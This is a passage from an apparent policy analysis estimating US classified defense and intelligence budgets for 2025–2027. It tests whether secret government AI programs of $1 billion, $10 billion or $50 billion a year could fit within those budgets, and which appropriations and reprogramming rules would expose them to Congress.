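| Classified research, all services | 35.3 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| Classified purchases, Air Force (inferred) | 26.7 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
| Classified acquisition | 62.0 | 65.8 | 86.6 |
| Whole acquisition budget | 329.9 | 434.2 | 756.8 |
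| Classified share | 18.8% | 15.2% | 11.4% |

Secret purchases have barely moved in three years. The whole of the 2027 increase is in research.

The falling share in the last row is misleading. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) splits the $1,450 billion request for 2027 into $1,100 billion of discretionary money and $350 billion that the administration hopes to get through reconciliation. About $280 billion of the reconciliation money is for acquisition, and none of it goes to the classified research rows, so it raises the total without raising the classified part. Measured against discretionary acquisition money only, and assuming the Air Force's classified purchases are all discretionary, the classified share is about 19% in both 2025 and 2026 and 18% in 2027, which means classified acquisition has grown roughly in step with the discretionary budget.

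### Operations money

The Department of War publishes a separate exhibit for operation and maintenance money, the O-1. The acquisition total above excludes classified operations. This omission is significant because an agency that rented chips from a cloud company would probably pay for them with operation and maintenance money.

The published intelligence totals add up to $131.9 billion for 2027, compared with $86.6 billion of classified acquisition. Even if all of that acquisition money were for intelligence, about $45 billion of intelligence spending would fall outside it. Some of that belongs to other departments or is listed under an open title in the defense budget, but salaries and running costs must be a large part.

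### The intelligence totals

For many years the government refused to publish even the total intelligence budget. In 1994 the House Appropriations Committee disclosed the figures by accident, and a *New York Times* headline put the spying budget at $28 billion. A lawsuit by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, led the Director of Central Intelligence to release the fiscal 1997 total, $26.6 billion. Regular disclosures stopped after 1998 and resumed in 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* lists the annual totals since then, which cover both the national and military programs from fiscal 2007 onward.

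The combined budget rose from $63.5 billion in 2007 to $80.1 billion in 2010, fell to $66.8 billion by 2015, and reached $106.3 billion in 2024. It then dropped to $101.1 billion in 2025. The 2025 request had implied a fall of almost that size, so in this case it was close to the enacted figure.

The fiscal year 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program (NIP) is $81.9 billion, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The request for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) is $50.0 billion, up almost half from $33.6 billion the year before, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

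The fiscal 2027 NIP request is $81.9 billion, identical to the 2026 request, but the evidence suggests that the figure is labelled with the right year. ODNI's release, dated 21 April 2026, names fiscal 2027 several times, and a Congressional Research Service primer had already given $81.9 billion for fiscal 2026 in November 2025. The match could therefore be a copying error only if ODNI itself reused the old figure. An exact repeat is unusual, though. Consecutive NIP budgets in the Federation's table, which covers 2005 to 2025, always differ by at least $0.2 billion.

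The figure is official and should stand until a better one is available. ODNI publishes no breakdown, so outsiders can't check the figure by adding up its parts. The Director normally publishes the appropriated total at the end of October, after the fiscal year ends, so the fiscal 2027 total is expected in October 2027.

### Why the totals can't be added

Suppose the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, orders a satellite for $3 billion and the money is in the Air Force's classified procurement row. The $3 billion counts toward the Pentagon's budget because the office is part of the Defense Department. It also counts toward the National Intelligence Program (NIP) because the satellite serves several departments. A reader who adds the NIP to the classified rows would count the satellite twice, for a total of $6 billion.

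The Military Intelligence Program overlaps even more, because all of it pays for the Defense Department's own needs. But some of it is outside the classified rows. The R-1 has open entries with "MIP" in their titles, including $21 million for sensors and other equipment carried by Marine Corps drones and $17 million for an Army project called "National Capabilities Integration".

The classified lines and the intelligence budget overlap. Some money is in both, such as the cost of a satellite bought through a classified row. Some is only in the intelligence total, such as the salary of an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) or the cost of the Marine Corps drone equipment. Some is only in the classified lines, such as the cost of a secret aircraft that drops bombs. Adding $131.9 billion to $86.6 billion gives $218.5 billion, which is certainly too high. The true total is that sum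 minus the overlap, which the government does not publish.

### The Air Force pass-through

The best public evidence on the overlap is the pass-through, the money in the Air Force's budget that goes to other agencies. The Pentagon requested $52.3 billion for the pass-through in 2027, or 13.4% of its $391.1 billion request for the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the pass-through at $45.2 billion in 2025 and $48.3 billion in 2026. The Pentagon had requested $51.5 billion for 2026, so Congress approved about 6% less than the request.

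The practice is more than sixty years old. It hides the size of individual intelligence agencies' budgets. If each agency had its own row, a foreign government could track that agency's spending from year to year. The Air Force was a convenient cover because it was already buying rockets and satellites, and the National Reconnaissance Office's existence was secret from 1961 to 1992. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, adds in *Bid to Rectify the “Black Budget” Fails* (2018) that the Air Force budget may also include money for the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department.

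Aftergood's article describes the most serious recent attempt to end the arrangement. In its report on the 2019 defense bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that the Air Force can neither change nor manage the pass-through money, which leaves its control once the budget process is over. The committee complained that this gave a misleading picture of how much the Air Force invests. The Senate proposed moving the money into the defense-wide accounts. In July 2018 the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's comptroller wrote to Congress about the plan, presumably to object, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it.

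The Air & Space Forces Association, which publishes the magazine, made the case again in a 2024 letter to Congress. It argues that the pass-through makes the two services' budget look bigger than it is and so costs them investment money. The association lobbies for both services, which is a reason for some caution about its complaint, but the pass-through figures come from the Air Force's budget presentation. The magazine reports that other proposals, which would have made the Pentagon label the money more clearly or study its effects, also failed.

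Two other figures for the pass-through can mislead. The Senate committee's figure of $22.0 billion for fiscal 2018 may cover only the part used for purchases, because the committee compared it with the Air Force's procurement budget alone. The pass-through may therefore not have more than doubled since then, as the figure seems to imply. In April 2026, before the details were out, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare* assumed that the pass-through would keep its usual share of 21% to 22%, which would have made it $80 billion or more. The actual request was a third lower. Estimating one part of a secret budget as a fixed percentage of the total is unsafe when the total is growing this fast.

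The pass-through helps to separate intelligence money from the Air Force's and Space Force's own classified spending. If all the pass-through money is in their classified acquisition rows, the two services kept about $5 billion of those rows in 2025 and $6 billion in 2026, and would keep $22 billion in 2027. These are minimums, because the services would keep more if some of the pass-through money were in other accounts.

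The jump of nearly $16 billion in 2027 is close to the $16.4 billion rise in the MIP request. The two increases may be partly the same money. New military surveillance satellites, for example, would be both classified Space Force research and military intelligence. The similarity could equally be a coincidence, and no public document shows which explanation is right.

### Earlier independent estimates

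Outside analysts have used this method for decades. In 1989, the Congressional Research Service published a guide to the "black budget", the usual nickname for secret military spending. The best-known later series came from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, where Todd Harrison analyzed each year's defense request.

For fiscal 2010, CSBA counted $35.8 billion in classified acquisition funding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom*. Adjusted for inflation, that was the second-highest figure since 1987 and more than double the 1995 low. The Air Force's share was about $29 billion, with $17 billion for purchases and $12 billion for research.

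Those results provide a check on the newer figures. CSBA found that the Air Force had just over 80% of the classified acquisition money. In the totals above, the Air Force and Space Force together have 81% in 2025, 83% in 2026 and 86% in the 2027 request. CSBA also found that classified programs made up 42% of Air Force procurement. The purchases inferred for 2025 are 44% of procurement for the Air Force and Space Force. The close match between these two percentages is evidence that the difference between the magazine's table and the R-1 is procurement.

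Prices have risen by roughly half since 2010, so CSBA's total would be about $54 billion today. The $62.0 billion for 2025 is moderately above that, and the request for 2027 is about 60% above it. If Congress grants the request, classified acquisition will probably be higher than in any year since at least 1987. Its share of the whole defense budget has changed little, from 5.4% of the $664 billion request for 2010 to 6.0% of the $1,450 billion request for 2027.

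### Low, central and high estimates

Two quantities are worth estimating. The first is classified acquisition money, which would pay for a program that bought its own chips. The second is all secret military and intelligence spending, which includes the operations money that might pay for rented chips.

| 2027 request, $ billion | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified acquisition | 87 | 93 | 98 |
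| All secret military and intelligence spending | 132 | 151 | 178 |

For acquisition, the low estimate is the $86.6 billion already described: the research rows labelled "Classified Programs" plus the Air Force's inferred purchases.

The central estimate adds eleven research rows, totaling $6.6 billion, whose titles are code names or close to it. These rows list an amount but not what it is for, so they are effectively classified. Eight belong to the Navy, including PILOT FISH ($1.3 billion), CHALK CORAL ($1.0 billion) and LINK EVERGREEN ($0.6 billion). The other three are WALKOFF, Regarding Trench, and "Special Programs" at the Missile Defense Agency, which would more than triple to $1.7 billion. The Navy's eight rows total $4.6 billion, compared with $2.8 billion in its official "Classified Programs" row, so searching the R-1 only for the word "classified" would miss most of the Navy's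 secret research.

The high estimate also allows for secret purchases by the Army, the Navy and the defense agencies. In 2010, the Air Force accounted for 81% of all labelled classified acquisition. If the Air Force and Space Force together had the same share, their $74.3 billion would imply a total of about $92 billion, $5 billion more than the low estimate. Adding the code-named rows brings the total to $98 billion.

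The second row of the table depends on the overlap. Its low estimate is the $131.9 billion for intelligence, which would be right only if that total already included all classified acquisition spending. That is surely too low, because the Pentagon also develops secret weapons.

For the high estimate, only the $52.3 billion pass-through overlaps with the intelligence total. Adding the high acquisition figure to the intelligence total and subtracting the pass-through gives $178 billion.

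The central estimate is $151 billion. It treats the pass-through and the defense agencies' classified research as intelligence money, which leaves about $25 billion in the labelled rows of the four services. The calculation assumes that half of this is also intelligence money and that none of the code-named research is. The one-half share is a judgment, and the range for this row is wide because little is known about the overlap.

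All of these figures are requests. If Congress cut the acquisition request by 6%, the same share it cut from the pass-through in 2026, the central estimate would fall from $93 billion to about $87 billion. The same central method gives $71 billion for 2026, the latest year Congress has funded.

### What the method misses

- Classified work can have an ordinary title. The B-21 bomber, for instance, appears in the R-1 as "Long Range Strike - Bomber", with $2.9 billion. Other open titles are so broad that they could cover many things. "Advanced Innovative Technologies" has $2.6 billion. A row called "Defense Autonomous Warfare Group" would grow from $0.2 billion to $54.6 billion, nearly all of it from reconciliation, which is more than the largest test sum in a single line that nobody has labelled classified.

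- The Pentagon exhibits omit other departments' secret work, such as the Department of Energy's classified nuclear weapons programs.

- Some of the intelligence budget is not secret. The NIP includes unclassified appropriations, and the MIP includes openly titled projects like the Marine Corps drone equipment. Counting both programs in full makes the second row of the table somewhat too high.

- The exhibits are snapshots. Officials can move money during the year, and the public sees the result only when the next year's "actual" column comes out, and then only as a new total.

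- Congress's changes are visible only as sums. The Senate Appropriations Committee's public statement on the 2026 defense act refers readers to a classified annex for any adjustments to classified programs, so an outsider can see that a row shrank but not which program lost money.

- A lump sum hides substitution. If the Air Force ended a $10 billion satellite program and started a $10 billion AI program in its place, the row would not change. The steady $27 billion to $29 billion in Air Force purchases is compatible with the same programs continuing for three years, or with a complete turnover every year.

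## Comparing the sums and looking for room

A $10 billion program equals about a sixth of the classified research request for 2027. The comparison is meaningful only if both figures cover the same year, use the same year's prices, count budget authority and treat equipment purchases the same way.

### The same terms on both sides

Suppose the government planned to build five one-gigawatt data centers over five years, at $38 billion each. The plan would cost $38 billion a year, or 65% of the $58.7 billion that the Pentagon requested for classified research in 2027. That is still a huge share. Comparing the plan's five-year total of $190 billion with a single year's request would overstate the share fivefold, making the plan look more than three times as large as the request.

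The opposite error, comparing a program's amortized cost with a budget request, makes the program look too cheap. One gigawatt has an amortized cost of about $8.5 billion a year, or 14% of the classified research request, but buying it would take about $39 billion in budget authority, or 66% of the request.

Buying machines also makes spending uneven from year to year, while renting costs stay about the same. A program that received $50 billion in its first year and bought its own machines would spend about $29 billion on chips and buildings. If it bought nothing more, it would need only $21 billion in the second year. The test sums assume level funding, so an owner would have to keep buying machines to spend the same amount each year.

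Inflation matters little over a single year. At 2.5%, the 2026 total for classified research rises from $37.2 billion to $38.1 billion in 2027 prices, and the increase requested for 2027 falls from $21.5 billion to $20.6 billion.

### The ratios

The earlier total of $86.6 billion for classified acquisition in the 2027 request left out $3.6 billion for the defense agencies, which appears in a "Classified Programs" row of the Department of War's procurement exhibit. Including that row brings classified acquisition to $90.1 billion in the 2027 request and $67.9 billion in 2026. The exhibit's Air Force row for 2027 is $27.2 billion, which supports the inferred figure of $27.9 billion. The remaining $0.7 billion is probably in another Air Force account.

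Two more purchase rows have titles that don't show what would be bought. The Air Force's "Special Update Program" would grow from $1.5 billion to $5.1 billion, and the Space Force's "Special Space Activities" from $0.7 billion to $2.0 billion. Adding those two and the code-named research rows gives $104 billion, above the earlier high estimate of $98 billion.

| Budget total | $ billion | $1 billion program | $10 billion program | $50 billion program |
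|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified research, 2026 total | 37.2 | 2.7% | 27% | 135% |
| Classified research, 2027 request | 58.7 | 1.7% | 17% | 85% |
| Classified acquisition, 2027 request | 90.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 55% |
| The same, plus code-named and vaguely titled rows | 104 | 1.0% | 10% | 48% |
| Military Intelligence Program, 2027 request | 50.0 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| National Intelligence Program, 2027 request | 81.9 | 1.2% | 12% | 61% |
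| Both intelligence programs, 2027 request | 131.9 | 0.8% | 8% | 38% |

The $1 billion program is at most 3% of any total. It is smaller than ordinary changes in a single row, such as the $1.9 billion rise in the Air Force's classified purchases in 2026. The $50 billion program is as large as the whole Military Intelligence Program (MIP) and larger than all the classified research money for 2026, the latest year Congress has funded.

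These percentages make the $10 billion program look easier to fit into the budget than it would be, because each row has its own managers and no official below the Secretary's office controls the whole total. The program would take 34% of the Air Force's classified research row or 58% of the Space Force's, and it would exceed the defense agencies' entire $9.0 billion row.

### Room in the growth

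A program that is small relative to a budget line can still fail to fit if all of that line's money is in use. A new program would most likely get its money from an increase in the budget, because that takes nothing from existing programs. The size of the increase depends heavily on which years one compares.

| Growth in classified research | $ billion | $1 billion program | $10 billion program | $50 billion program |
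|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 actual to 2026 total | 1.9 | 53% | 5.3 times | 27 times |
| 2026 request to 2027 request | 14.8 | 7% | 68% | 3.4 times |
| 2026 total to 2027 request | 21.5 | 5% | 46% | 2.3 times |
| 2026 total to 2027 request, if trimmed by 15% | 12.5 | 8% | 80% | 4.0 times |

The second and fourth rows use the previous year's request. In June 2025 the Department of Defense asked for $43.9 billion for classified research in 2026. The total for that year is now $37.2 billion, 15% less than the request, even with the reconciliation money. If the 2027 request were reduced by the same percentage, classified research would come to about $50 billion and the growth would shrink to $12.5 billion. A $10 billion program would then take four-fifths of the growth across all the services.

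The first row shows how unusual the 2027 request is. The growth in these rows between 2025 and 2026 was too small to cover a $10 billion program, and a $1 billion program would have taken half of it.

Growth across the rest of the budget explains much of the 2027 increase. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's comparison of the 2026 and 2027 budgets, the classified programs of the Air Force and Space Force grow by 36% and the rest of their department's budget grows by 28%. If the classified programs had grown only as fast as the rest, they would have reached $70.0 billion instead of $74.3 billion. The $4.3 billion difference needs a separate explanation. It could cover the $1 billion program four times over, but less than half of the $10 billion one.

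The pass-through rises by only $4.1 billion in 2027, while the Air Force and Space Force's own share of the classified rows may grow by almost $16 billion. A $10 billion program could fit into the services' growth if either of them ran it. An intelligence agency that depended on the pass-through would have to cut something else to make room for the program.

The published intelligence totals point the same way, except for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP). The National Intelligence Program (NIP) request for 2027 is no higher than the request for 2026. It is $8.6 billion above the $73.3 billion that Congress appropriated for 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), but that increase spans two years and the 2025 figure includes supplemental money. The MIP request rises by $16.4 billion, or 49%, and the Pentagon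 keeps the reasons classified, as Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* reported. That increase is large enough to include a $10 billion program.

### What the lines already pay for

Outsiders know little about the contents of the classified rows, and most of what they know comes from leaks. The most detailed information dates from 2013, when *The Washington Post* published parts of that year's intelligence budget request, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). Of the $52.6 billion requested for the NIP, $14.7 billion was for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), $10.8 billion for the NSA's program and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites.

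If those shares still held, the 2027 request would contain about $16 billion for the satellite office and $56 billion for the three agencies together. These are rough estimates, because an agency's share can change a great deal in that time. On these estimates, the $10 billion program would cost well over half as much as American spy satellites, and the $50 billion program would cost nearly as much as the CIA, the NSA and the satellite office combined.

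Reporters have also priced a few individual projects. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX was building a network of hundreds of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office under a $1.8 billion contract signed in 2021. That contract covers several years of work, so even the $1 billion program would probably cost more per year than the network. *Aviation Week* described a secret stealth drone, the RQ-180, in 2013, but the Air Force has never published its cost.

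Many of the most expensive new weapons have public budget lines rather than classified ones. The Congressional Research Service lists the 2027 requests for the B-21 bomber ($6.1 billion), the F-47 fighter ($5.0 billion) and the drones meant to fly alongside fighters ($2.6 billion). The Space Force also publicly requested $7.1 billion to buy satellites that track aircraft. Canceling any of these programs would free money, but the public would see the cut.

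The $10 billion program would cost almost as much as the B-21 and the F-47 together cost in one year. The Congressional Research Service lists about thirty types of aircraft, from bombers to helicopters, for which the Pentagon requested $59.9 billion in discretionary money. The $50 billion program would cost more than four-fifths of that amount.

### What would have to go

Congress may not grant the new money in full. Without it, a secret AI program would have to replace something.

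A $1 billion cut would be unpleasant but ordinary. It would equal about 4% of the Air Force's classified purchases, and managers could make it by slowing several projects without ending any.

To free up $10 billion, managers would have to end large projects. They could stop all the defense agencies' classified research, which probably includes the NSA's, and still be $1 billion short. Or they could cut the Air Force's classified purchases by more than a third. Much of that purchasing budget is probably pass-through money for satellites, and a gap in satellite coverage would affect every military command and intelligence agency that uses the images.

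No plausible set of cuts would cover $50 billion. Canceling every secret research project in the Air Force and the Space Force would free $46.4 billion, based on the 2027 request.

### The case that the money fits

Classified acquisition would grow by about a third in 2027, with $21.5 billion more for secret research, $1.4 billion more for the defense agencies' secret purchases, and $4.9 billion more for the two vaguely titled rows. The $16.4 billion rise in the MIP probably overlaps with some of that. Public documents do not explain any of these increases. A $10 billion AI program could fit within less than half of the increase in secret research, and an outsider comparing this budget with last year's could not tell it from a new satellite program.

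The Space Force is the strongest example. Its classified research money would rise from $6.6 billion to $17.3 billion in one year, which Machi rounded up to a tripling in *Fiscal 2027 Request Positions Space Force To Ramp Up R&D Portfolio*. Satellites surely account for much of it, but no public document gives the amount.

The argument is stronger if a new program replaces an old one, because the budget row then stays unchanged. Large programs do end, for example when a satellite series is complete or an aircraft moves into the open budget. For a $1 billion program, the argument is hard to fault, at least on whether the public would notice. For a $10 billion program, it depends on a year like 2027, because a program that size could have fit into the increase requested for 2027 but not into the 2026 increase.

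### The case that it does not

Each of those increases already has people who expect to spend it. In testimony to House appropriators, the Department of the Air Force (2026) put its 2027 request, excluding the pass-through, at $338.8 billion, up 38% from the amount enacted for 2026. It said the money was concentrated on work it could carry out quickly, much of it under contracts that can absorb more funds, with factories and staff already in place. Officials have an interest in making a huge request look manageable, and the testimony covers unclassified as well as classified programs. But if the testimony is accurate, contractors and program managers are already waiting for most of the increase, and an AI program that took $10 billion of it would leave some of them without money they expect.

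The government also divides the money much more finely than the public rows suggest. Before an agency can commit its appropriation, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases the money in portions, a step called apportionment. The website OpenOMB publishes the unclassified parts of these decisions. OpenOMB's *Other Procurement, Air Force* covers the account that holds the $27.2 billion row for classified purchases. A footnote provides for a classified attachment that assigns sums to specific classified programs. The agency must distribute that money "in full" and spend it "without change" unless OMB issues a new apportionment.

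Congress checks small changes too. The Department of War's *Classified #2*, a fiscal 2026 form, records an attempt to start a secret project in the Air Force's classified research row after Congress had set the budget. The department proposed moving $111.5 million from other classified rows and a defense-wide operations account. The form shows that sum cut to $91.5 million, with the note "source denied by Congress". The missing $20 million seems to be money the department had meant to take from the Air Force's classified purchases. Funding the $1 billion program for a year would take eleven transfers of $91.5 million.

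The open budget shows how closely the committees examine proposed increases. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $3.2 billion less than the Pentagon requested for the weapons that the Congressional Research Service tracks. It cut the Army's request for a new combat vehicle, the XM30, from $0.84 billion to $0.32 billion because it judged the money "early to need". The Senate Armed Services Committee took money from a Navy hypersonic missile partly because of an "unjustified increase". By contrast, the House proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the request for selected weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A $10 billion AI program would be larger than either the $3.2 billion cut or the $1.7 billion increase to the whole list. The committees make their classified adjustments in secret, so an outsider can't show that they are equally strict there, but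 the classified form suggests that they are at least attentive.

This argument does not rule out the $1 billion program if the people who run that budget row want it and request it by name. It is much stronger against the $10 billion program, which would anger managers at several agencies, each with a classified budget book to defend before a committee. It is hardly needed against the $50 billion program, which the arithmetic already rules out.

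The two cases disagree mainly about who would notice. The first shows that, in an exceptional year, a $10 billion program could escape the notice of a public reader, who sees only the budget's sums. The second is about the officials who would lose money and the committees they report to, so both can be right. But for $10 billion a year to go unnoticed by everyone outside a few leaders, those officials would have to stay silent, and nothing in the public record gives a reason to expect that.

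### When AI costs outgrow the lines

The comparison so far has treated the test sums as fixed, but the cost of keeping up with leading AI companies has grown several times faster than any part of the defense budget. A program that fits this year may therefore not fit next year.

The time it takes a program to outgrow the classified lines follows from four numbers:

*Years = ln(classified money now ÷ program cost now) ÷ ln(program's yearly growth factor ÷ classified money's yearly growth factor)*

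Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and a growth factor of 3 means a cost triples each year. The table applies the formula to the $90.1 billion of classified acquisition. The first time in each cell is for a total that grows 3.8% a year, its average pace from 2010 to 2025. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments counted $35.8 billion in 2010. The second time is for a total that grows 33% a year, as it would between 2026 and the 2027 request.

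| Yearly growth in the program's cost | $1 billion program | $10 billion program | $50 billion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times, like OpenAI's computing bill | 4.2 to 5.5 years | 2.1 to 2.7 years | 0.6 to 0.7 years |
| 2.4 times, Epoch AI's estimate for single training runs | 5.4 to 7.6 years | 2.6 to 3.7 years | 0.7 to 1.0 years |
| 1.8 times, if frontier compute slows to 2.3 times a year and chips get 30% more computing per dollar | 8.4 to 15.6 years | 4.1 to 7.6 years | 1.1 to 2.0 years |

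A program that cost $50 billion in fiscal 2027 and grew as fast as OpenAI's bill would take up all classified acquisition money in about seven to nine months. Even in the slowest case, it would do so by about 2029. The growth rate in the second line is generous, because 33% a year would take classified acquisition to about $210 billion by 2030.

Some of the simplifications make these times too short, since staff costs, for example, do not triple every year. If the 40% of the budget not spent on computing stayed flat, the $50 billion program would last about three to six months longer at the 3.8% rate. A program that owned its machines would also last longer, because it could still use its first-year machines in the second year. In the slowest case, it could keep up by spending $50 billion in both 2027 and 2028, about $88 billion in 2029 and about $157 billion in 2030. Its 2030 spending would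 exceed the classified total if that total grew at 3.8%.

No program could take all the classified money, because the satellites and aircraft would have to stop. Ignoring this is another simplification, and it makes the estimated times far too long. If the limit were a quarter of the total, the $50 billion program would already be over it. The $10 billion program would reach it in about nine months if its costs tripled each year, or in eighteen months in the slowest case.

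The yearly increases become a problem before the totals do. A $10 billion program whose costs tripled each year would need $20 billion more in its second year, nearly the whole rise in classified research requested for 2027, and $60 billion more in its third. Each increase would have to compete with every other secret project and would give the committees another reason to ask what the money was for. The $1 billion program could triple twice, to $9 billion, before it needed an increase about as large as the $10 billion program's first.

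A program can avoid all of this by keeping its budget flat, but it would fall behind. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, a program that rents machines on a flat budget would see its computing power relative to the frontier fall to about a quarter of its starting level after one year and under 2% after three. A $1 billion program with a flat budget could stay in a classified row for decades, but it would begin two to three years behind the leading companies and fall further behind each year unless it took its models from them.

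## The rules for moving money into a classified program

Even if a classified budget line had $10 billion to spare, officials could not simply spend it on AI. Congress attaches conditions to the money it appropriates, and classification removes few of them. The conditions below appear in roughly the order a budget officer would meet them when starting a frontier AI program with existing funds.

### Purpose and amount

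A law dating from 1809 lets officials spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. Those purposes can look very broad, because the text of a defense act gives the Air Force a single total for research. The detail is in accompanying tables. The defense part of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) gives those tables, and the ones in its classified annex, the force of law. An officer with the right clearance can therefore look up what a secret sum is for, although the public exhibit shows only a combined total. Spending satellite money on AI chips without further steps would break the law, even if the same row of the public exhibit covered both.

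The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated, to commit it before Congress acts, or to exceed the portions that OMB releases. Knowingly and willfully breaking it is a felony punishable by up to two years in prison, and agencies must report every violation to the President and Congress. No one is known to have been convicted under the Act, and the usual penalty is a reprimand. An officer who pays from the wrong account must correct the books by charging the right one, and if that account is empty, the mistake also violates the Act.

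A large balance therefore gives officials little freedom. The Pentagon began fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier years that it could still commit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). That is more than seven times the largest test sum, but Congress had specified purposes for all of it, such as shipbuilding, research and construction.

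The 2026 act also bars officials from transferring a defense program's budget to an agency the act does not cover unless Congress expressly agrees. That would matter if the Department of Energy ran the project, as the Harrises would probably prefer.

### Separate accounts

Each kind of defense money has its own limits, and an AI program would run into several of them:

- **Operation and maintenance:** This money may buy items costing up to $350,000 each. At Bernstein's price, one rack of 72 GPUs costs about seventeen times that, and Pentagon accounting rules price a system as a whole. The account could pay for electricity and rented computing, but not for the racks.
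- **Research:** Officials may not use it to buy finished equipment for operational use. Computers for experiments qualify. Machines that ran the finished model for military units would generally need procurement money.
- **Procurement:** A multiyear purchase contract worth more than $500 million needs a specific provision in the act. Even the $1 billion program, which would spend about $600 million a year on computing, would need one to order chips for several years at once.

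Another clause bars the Pentagon from buying a foreign-made supercomputer unless the Secretary certifies to the defense committees that national security requires the purchase and that no American manufacturer can supply the machine. Taiwan makes many of the most advanced AI chips, so lawyers would have to decide whether a cluster assembled from them in Texas counts as American. Whatever they decide, the question could bring the purchase to the committees' attention.

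Congress has allowed a few software programs to pay for research, purchases and operations from a single source of funds. The 2026 act names eight and bars adding any more that year.

The act contains small amounts of flexible secret money. It provides $27.7 million for unnamed classified activities, exempt from the limit on the cost of each item. The services, the Secretary's office and the inspector general may together spend about $72 million on emergencies and confidential military purposes. The largest sum, $218 million in the Army's operations account, never expires and may pay for land, construction and contracts, but the public text doesn't give its purpose. Together, the three sums come to less than a third of the $1 billion program.

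### New starts

A "new start" is a program that Congress has not funded before. Under the 2026 act, officials may reprogram money into a new start only if the work must begin immediately in the interest of national security, and only after written notice to the congressional defense committees. The act defines these as the House and Senate armed services committees and the defense subcommittees of the two appropriations committees. For a special access program, officials must give the same four bodies thirty days' notice.

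For NIP money, the act requires thirty days' notice to the two intelligence committees and the two defense appropriations subcommittees. Officials may shorten the notice period for urgent needs.

A late defense act can prevent the Pentagon from starting new programs. Congress had not passed the fiscal 2026 act when the year began, and funding lapsed for 42 days. A stopgap law then provided money until 30 January 2026 but barred new research programs. After another short lapse, the full-year act became law on 3 February. For the first four months of the fiscal year, the Pentagon therefore could not ordinarily have started a new AI research program with that year's money.

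### Reprogramming and its limits

Reprogramming, in the narrow sense, is moving money between programs within one account. Moving it from one account to another, such as from Air Force procurement to Air Force research, is a transfer and must be authorized by law. The Pentagon uses the same forms for both.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* limits moves without prior approval from the defense committees to $15 million for each budget line, or 20% of the line for procurement and research lines under $75 million. The limit applies to the total for the year, so ten moves of $14 million into the same line count as $140 million and need approval.

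The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action* (December 2025) lists four grounds for seeking approval: the move uses transfer authority, exceeds the threshold, affects an item in which Congress has taken a special interest, or is a new start. An AI program created inside existing budget lines would meet at least two of these at any of the test sums.

Special interest items are those for which Congress has added or cut money. The Department of Defense's *Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) lists the starting amounts against which congressional committees measure later moves. It marks hundreds of increases that officials can't reduce without approval, including a $12.5 million "classified adjustment" in the Army's operations account, so the rule covers some classified money. The Pentagon may not move any of the year's money before it delivers this list, except in an emergency. Its letters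 to the committees are dated 4 March 2026.

Transfers also have a yearly ceiling. For 2026 the Secretary of Defense may transfer up to $6 billion between accounts, about 0.7% of the act's total, and the Director of National Intelligence may transfer up to $1.5 billion of NIP money. Both need OMB's approval and may transfer money only for higher priorities that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the budget, and never for an item that Congress has refused. The Secretary can't use the $6 billion authority on procurement or research amounts in the binding tables, except to move the money to the account where it can be properly spent. Because the annex is secret, outsiders can't tell how much classified money this restriction covers.

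The ceilings do not cover every large move. In fiscal 2026 the Department of Defense transferred $4.7 billion from the Navy's shipbuilding account to a fund for ballistic missile submarines. A separate law allows that transfer, and the money's purpose did not change.

Classified moves of money under these rules are much smaller. In July 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) used the intelligence authority to move $23.8 million, and said openly that this changed the funds' purpose. The secret Air Force project that Congress trimmed to $91.5 million also drew on intelligence money. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action* for that project shows that $105.5 million of the original $111.5 million request counted against the Director's ceiling. The other $6 million was already in the Air Force research account.

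The Pentagon filed that request as an "internal" action, which normally does not need prior approval, and the law required it only to notify Congress. Congress blocked part of the request anyway. A notice requirement can therefore give Congress a veto in practice, at least when the Pentagon chooses to comply.

The Pentagon publishes these forms with the amounts but not the purpose. If the Pentagon published a classified move of $1 billion, it would stand out next to $23.8 million and $91.5 million.

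The Army asked for a higher threshold of $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research. The appropriators refused, saying the department should first make full use of the flexibility it already had, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). Even a $50 million threshold would be a twentieth of the smallest test sum.

Congress sets the transfer ceilings each year. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800 National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark* again has a section on general transfer authority, so the House evidently intends to renew it. The 2026 ceilings are the latest Congress has enacted.

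### The test sums under these rules

| Limit in fiscal 2026 | $1 billion program | $10 billion program | $50 billion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves without prior approval, $15 million | 67 times the limit | 667 times | 3,333 times |
| Pentagon transfers, $6 billion | 17% of the limit | 1.7 times | 8.3 times |
| NIP transfers, $1.5 billion | 67% of the limit | 6.7 times | 33 times |
| What the program would need | Committee consent | In practice, a new appropriation | A new appropriation |

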